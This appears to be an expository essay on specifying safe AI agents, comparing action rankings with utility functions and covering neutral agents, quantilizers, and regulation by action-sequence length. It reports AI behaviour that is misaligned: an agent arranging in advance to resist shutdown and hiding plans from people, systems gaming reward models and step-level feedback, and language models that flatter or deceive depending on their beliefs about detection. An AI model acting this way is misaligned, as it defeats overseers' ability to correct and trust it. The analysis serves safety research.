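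An agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn whether its prospects are good or bad, and good prospects come with a high risk of early shutdown. It could build a robot now that will prevent shutdown only if the prospects turn out to be good. A larger share of the histories with a late shutdown would then have good prospects. In Thornley's example, this raises the expected total for a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.3 and leaves the total for an early one unchanged, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley thinks such arrangements will usually take too many resources and be easy for people to spot because the agent has no reason to spend resources on hiding them.

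The same reply must also work for agents that build other agents. A copy of a neutral agent is neutral too, and building a different kind would take extra work. But in the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that the new agents will be neutral.

Neutral agents try to avoid obstacles other than shutdown. For example, a neutral robot would wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road. An agent would therefore have a reason to hide a bad plan if it expected people to respond by obstructing the plan, such as by destroying its equipment, but leave it running. The proposal works best if people notice bad behaviour early and respond first by switching the agent off.

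## Difficulties shared by objectives and action rankings

Quantilizers and neutral agents can limit the damage from a flawed objective or ranking, but they don't correct the flaw. Ranking action sequences instead of scoring outcomes avoids some flaws, leaves others unchanged and makes a few worse.

### An option nobody foresaw

Suppose the hospital robot discovers a fifth course of action, in which it blocks the emergency lift so that it can ride up without waiting. It delivers the medicine in four minutes, but nobody can use the lift to take a patient to surgery in the meantime.

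The hospital has specified the task in two ways. The first ranks actions by rules that put the fire door first, then disturbance to patients, then lateness. The second is a utility function that adds one point for each minute saved compared with taking the corridor, and subtracts 10 for an open fire door and 10 for each patient disturbed. Both treat a missing delivery as an hour's wait.

| Action sequence | Fire doors left open | Patients disturbed | Minutes | Place in the ranking | Utility |
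|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the lift | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1st | 5 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2nd | 0 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 60 | 3rd | −51 |
| Ward | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4th | −6 |
| Fire door | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5th | −4 |

No rule mentions lifts and neither does the utility function, so blocking the lift comes first in both.

The hospital can correct either specification once it notices the problem. It can add a penalty of more than 5 for blocking the lift to the utility function, or place a rule against blocking the lift above lateness in the ranking. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses a strict preference, but the hospital needs to reverse one, because the rulebook ranks the lift strictly above the corridor. Counting lateness only beyond ten minutes would help only partly, because the lift and the corridor would then tie and the robot would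 have no reason either to block the lift or to avoid blocking it.

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a failure once they have identified it. But objectives and rules can both fail in too many ways to list in advance.

Action rankings do have one defence that outcome-based objectives lack, because developers know which commands a robot can issue but can't list all the states a hospital might be in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) makes this point about AI agents in general. A hospital can therefore use a restrictive default, under which the robot calls the lift only if someone has approved that command. But a robot that serves several floors needs the lift, and once the hospital approves the command, the robot can also issue it at the wrong moment.

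### Too many sequences to judge

A robot that chooses among 10 commands at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible action sequences. A billion people each judging one sequence per second would need about 3,000 years to judge them all. There are even more policies, because a policy can respond to what the robot observes. If a sensor gives one of two readings after each step, the robot may have to act after any of 1,048,575 series of readings, so it has 10 to the power of 1,048,575 policies.

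There may be far fewer outcomes than action sequences. An agent that takes 20 steps on an open grid, each north, south, east or west, can do so in about a trillion ways but can finish on only 441 squares. If only the finishing square matters, a designer has to score 441 outcomes to specify an objective, but order about a trillion sequences to specify a ranking. Size is therefore a bigger problem for rankings when many routes lead to the same outcome and it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. The difference shrinks as designers describe outcomes in more detail. If an outcome includes the position of every door, bed and person, nearly every sequence may lead to a different outcome.

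The proposed methods avoid judging the sequences one by one. A rulebook reduces each sequence to a few measurements, and a learned ranking generalises from people's answers about some sequences to the rest. Another option is for an overseer to judge only the next action, as in MONA. For a trip of 20 steps with 10 possible commands at each step, the overseer would make 200 judgements. However, the overseer may approve a series of steps that are each harmless alone but harmful together.

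### Searching for the top of the ranking

A ranking that generalises from a few judgements will be wrong about some sequences, and an agent that searches for the top-ranked sequence is likely to find one of these. Suppose one sequence in a million is disastrous, but the ranking puts it above every good one. The agent considers some number of sequences at random and carries out the one ranked highest.

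| Sequences considered | Chance of choosing a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The ranking is excellent by ordinary standards. If the hospital tested it on 1,000 random sequences, the test would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. Up to a point, considering more sequences also helps, because the robot finds quicker harmless routes.

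Language models show the same pattern. Developers often have a model write several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports research showing that, for a broad class of such methods, quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. This is direct evidence about rankings, because picking the highest-scoring answer uses only the order of the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise describes how a system can exploit an evaluator's mistakes through selection, without further training.

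Reward models can make trivial mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining several reward models makes such errors harder to exploit but doesn't solve the problem. The paper recommends pessimism about the scores instead.

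Systems can also exploit feedback that judges steps instead of results. Some reward models score each step of a system's reasoning, which is close to ranking its actions. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that systems trained with this kind of feedback earned nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the AI researcher TurnTrout concludes that designers shouldn't build agents that search all plans for the one an evaluator rates highest. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so some will fool any realistic evaluator. TurnTrout imagines enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some long series of actions would impair their thinking so badly that they would stop early and report a huge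 number. A commenter answered that these humans would spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and their AI helpers, and would then refuse to rate any plan they still couldn't assess safely. A partial ordering allows such refusals because it can leave plans unranked. Refusing works only if the evaluators can recognise which plans they can't assess safely, and TurnTrout replied that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure would fail.

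TurnTrout's alternative is an agent that thinks more like a person. TurnTrout usually considers at most three plans, and expects a sensible agent to avoid lines of thought that might trick it, since being tricked would get it less of what it wants. This protects an agent only from errors that it would recognise as errors. For example, a robot whose ranking omits lifts would not recognise a plan to block one as an error.

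A critic in the discussion raised two further objections. The first was that people each consider few plans and still invent cults and destructive ideologies, and an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. The second was that an AI that always looked for the best plan might outcompete one that didn't. TurnTrout thinks such an AI would instead be at a disadvantage, because an agent that considers every plan wastes effort defending itself against the bad ones.

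Another commenter suggested that agents should choose highly rated options more often, but not always the top one. The critic replied that a flawed agent that rates avoiding shutdown far above everything else would still choose it almost every time. Using only the ranking of actions does help here, because a quantilizer limits a plan's probability no matter how high its rating is.

### What an action counts as

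The robot's motors receive commands such as "move forward" and "press button 3", none of which refers to blocking a lift. Whether a sequence of commands blocks the lift depends on where the robot is standing, and whether that harms anyone depends on who needs the lift. Deception also depends on the circumstances, since the message "medicine delivered" is false if the medicine hasn't arrived, but the robot sends the same characters either way.

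A ranking of bare commands can't distinguish these cases. If a ranking instead orders sequences by whether they deceive or harm people, the agent needs a model of the world to tell which sequences do so. An agent with an outcome-based objective also needs one to predict outcomes. Applying a ranking is often easier, since checking whether a message is true takes less foresight than predicting all its consequences. But a prohibition on harm that covers distant effects requires as much prediction as any objective.

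*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent chooses rationally but can't represent the world correctly. In the first example, an assistant can correct a user's mistake or flatter the user by agreeing. Users approve of honesty with one probability and of flattery with another. The assistant assumes these probabilities add up to 1, so it believes that if one kind of answer is popular, the other must be unpopular.

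Suppose users approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones. An assistant that always flatters sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would earn only 40% and goes on flattering. An assistant that is always honest sees 80% approval and stays honest. If the assistant mixes the two, the one-number belief that best fits the results is

θ = π · 0.6 + (1 − π) · (1 − 0.8)

where π is how often it flatters and θ is the approval it expects for flattery. It prefers flattery when θ is above one half, which happens when it already flatters more than three-quarters of the time.

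| Approval of honesty | Approval of flattery | With correct beliefs | With the one-number belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 60% | Honest | Can settle into either habit |
| 40% | 30% | Honest | Can switch back and forth |

This assistant is therefore guaranteed to be honest only if users approve of honest answers more than half the time and flattering ones less than half the time. It is not enough for users to approve of honest answers more often than flattering ones. Xu and colleagues simulated this choice with six language models, giving each the results of its recent answers, and the models' behaviour broadly matched the theory.

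An action ranking can fail in the same way if it depends on predicted effects. Suppose the hospital ranks routes by their probability of disturbing nobody, which is actually 80% for the corridor and 60% for the ward. A robot that assumes one route must be busy whenever the other is quiet could keep using the ward, even though the ranking is exactly what the hospital wanted. If the hospital had directly ranked the corridor above the ward, the robot's false belief wouldn't matter.

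Xu and colleagues' second experiment offered a riskier choice, in which an honest action earned 10 points and a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded but lost 100 if detected. Deception therefore had the higher expected score only if the probability of detection was below 45%. The researchers prompted the models with different beliefs about this probability. When models were led to believe that it was at most 10%, they deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain and they could observe their failures. They almost never deceived when led to believe that it was at least 90%, even if nobody would have caught them. Models with a broad range of beliefs, from 10% to 60%, fell in between.

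The prompts nearly determined the answer, so the experiment is evidence that models act on beliefs they are given, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such beliefs. Xu and colleagues nevertheless propose making agents safe by designing what they can believe. If an agent can't believe that the risk of detection is below the break-even point, it will never choose deception.

This remedy weakens as the reward for deception grows. If successful deception earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the break-even point would rise from 45% to 90%. At 10,000 points, it would be about 99%, and an agent that believed the risk was 95% would deceive. A ranking that puts every honest action above every deceptive one has no break-even point. But the agent must still recognise deception, and an agent with a faulty model of its listeners may mistake a misleading message for an honest one.

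### Does the information bound apply to rankings?

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues on how much information a safe objective needs covers only outcome-based objectives. The following extension to rankings isn't in their paper, and it depends on what is being ranked.

In a deterministic world, a safe ranking of outcomes needs as much information as a safe proxy reward. Giving higher-ranked outcomes higher numbers turns the ranking into a proxy reward that contains no more information and leads to the same choices. If the ranking were safe with fewer bits than the theorem requires, this proxy would be too, which the theorem rules out.

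A robot that follows a ranking of bare action sequences never has to go past the first sequence on the list, because it can always issue its own commands, whatever state the hospital is in. Designers need a long list of fallbacks when they rank outcomes, because most outcomes turn out to be impossible.

The theorem also relies on a clueless robot doing less damage than one that expertly pursues an arbitrary outcome. This difference disappears with bare sequences, because a robot that follows an arbitrary ranking of sequences carries out an arbitrary sequence without using any expertise to reach a bad outcome.

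Naming one harmless sequence out of the 10²⁰ therefore takes at most 67 bits, or fewer than nine bytes. However, the robot will carry out this sequence whatever it learns, even if a trolley is blocking the corridor. Designers could instead name a policy that responds to a sensor at each step. If the sensor has two possible readings, this takes at most about 3.5 million bits, which is still less than half a megabyte. But then they have to work out for themselves what the robot should do after every series of readings.

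Designers usually want something like "deliver the medicine by any route that harms nobody", which lets the robot find its own route. This ranks sequences of actions by their effects, and a given effect may be impossible on some days, so the designers again need to specify alternatives. In the worst case, they have to rank outcomes again and need as much information as before.

Designers can avoid the danger by ranking "stay put" directly below a short list of approved effects. An outcome-based objective can't do this, since it can't refer to what the robot does. Suppose each approved effect has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, independently of the others. With 100 approved effects, the robot stays put 99.99% of the time. The list would need about 693,000 effects for the robot to act half the time. With this fallback, designers need very little information to keep the robot safe,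 but they still need a great deal to make it useful.

These numbers assume independent rewards, as the original theorem does, so both safety and usefulness should be easier to achieve with real instructions. The fallback also has to be harmless, so stopping is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway.

### Safety against usefulness

How much usefulness designers should give up depends on what they compare the agent with. Much theoretical work compares it with the best possible agent, so a robot that always takes the corridor counts as a failure if a quicker harmless route exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other standards. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed an agent. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world in a random arrangement.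 An agent does harm if its results are worse than the baseline, and the harm becomes more catastrophic as the results approach the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

The orthogonal value was chosen instead of the worst possible one because the usual worry about AI isn't malice. The analogy is to people cutting down a rainforest for their own purposes, which is terrible for the animals but not as bad as deliberate torture.

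By these standards, a cautious ranking that keeps the robot in the corridor does no harm as long as the porters the robot replaces were no better. But an idle agent is safe only if someone else is still doing its job. A robot that stays in the pharmacy may be worse than the baseline, because a porter would have delivered the medicine if the hospital had never bought the robot.

Action rankings generally limit an agent's usefulness more than outcome-based objectives do. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But someone who had to rank the agent's experiments might put the crucial one near the bottom. Defenders of action-based methods can reply that an agent may pursue an objective within a set of permitted actions, and that people can widen the set as they gain experience, though someone still has to decide which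 actions are safe enough to permit.

### Regulating agents by their action sequences

Osogami would make such decisions part of the law. Existing rules often treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami argues that this misses agents whose abilities come mainly from computation they perform while planning, and proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement.

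Developers would remove inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and keep only those acceptable individually under normal conditions. Regulators would then raise the limit on sequence length step by step. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries a *very low* risk of global catastrophe, they assume that sequences of T actions carry a *low* risk and allow them. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit with an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached its limit would stop, or consult a person and continue under supervision.

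Osogami judges sequences without reference to the state of the world, because nobody can observe all of that state or knows which parts of it might lead to a catastrophe. A sequence must be acceptable from any starting point that people would normally encounter without the agent. Emergencies are normal in a hospital, so this standard would rule out blocking the emergency lift, even on a quiet night. It might also prevent the robot from ever using that lift. Osogami suggests that the starting point may matter little in practice, since its effect gradually fades in some systems, but concedes that real environments rarely behave this way, and the starting point matters a great deal over a four-minute delivery.

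The step from T − 1 to T can also fail. The fire officer accepted one open door but not two, and a single extra action may open the second. It is hard to gather enough evidence beforehand because there are so many sequences. With 10 commands, there are 10¹⁹ sequences of 19 steps. If inspectors watched a million of them without seeing a disaster, they could be 95% confident that the risk was below about three in a million, but only for an agent that chose its sequences in the same way. A more capable agent might choose sequences that nobody had tested.

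Osogami accepts that length is only a rough guide to risk, since a thousand trips along the corridor may be harmless and a theft may take three steps. The argument for a limit is that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, both good and bad, so there are more dangerous possibilities. Osogami intends the limit to slow the spread of autonomous agents, and presents it as a starting point to use alongside other rules.

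Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as a request to another program, and leaving out the agent's internal reasoning. But a single request can start a program that takes thousands of further actions. If several agents work together, Osogami would count all their actions in one graph, with the same kind of limit on its size. The agents or a central controller would then have to track every agent's actions, and Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.
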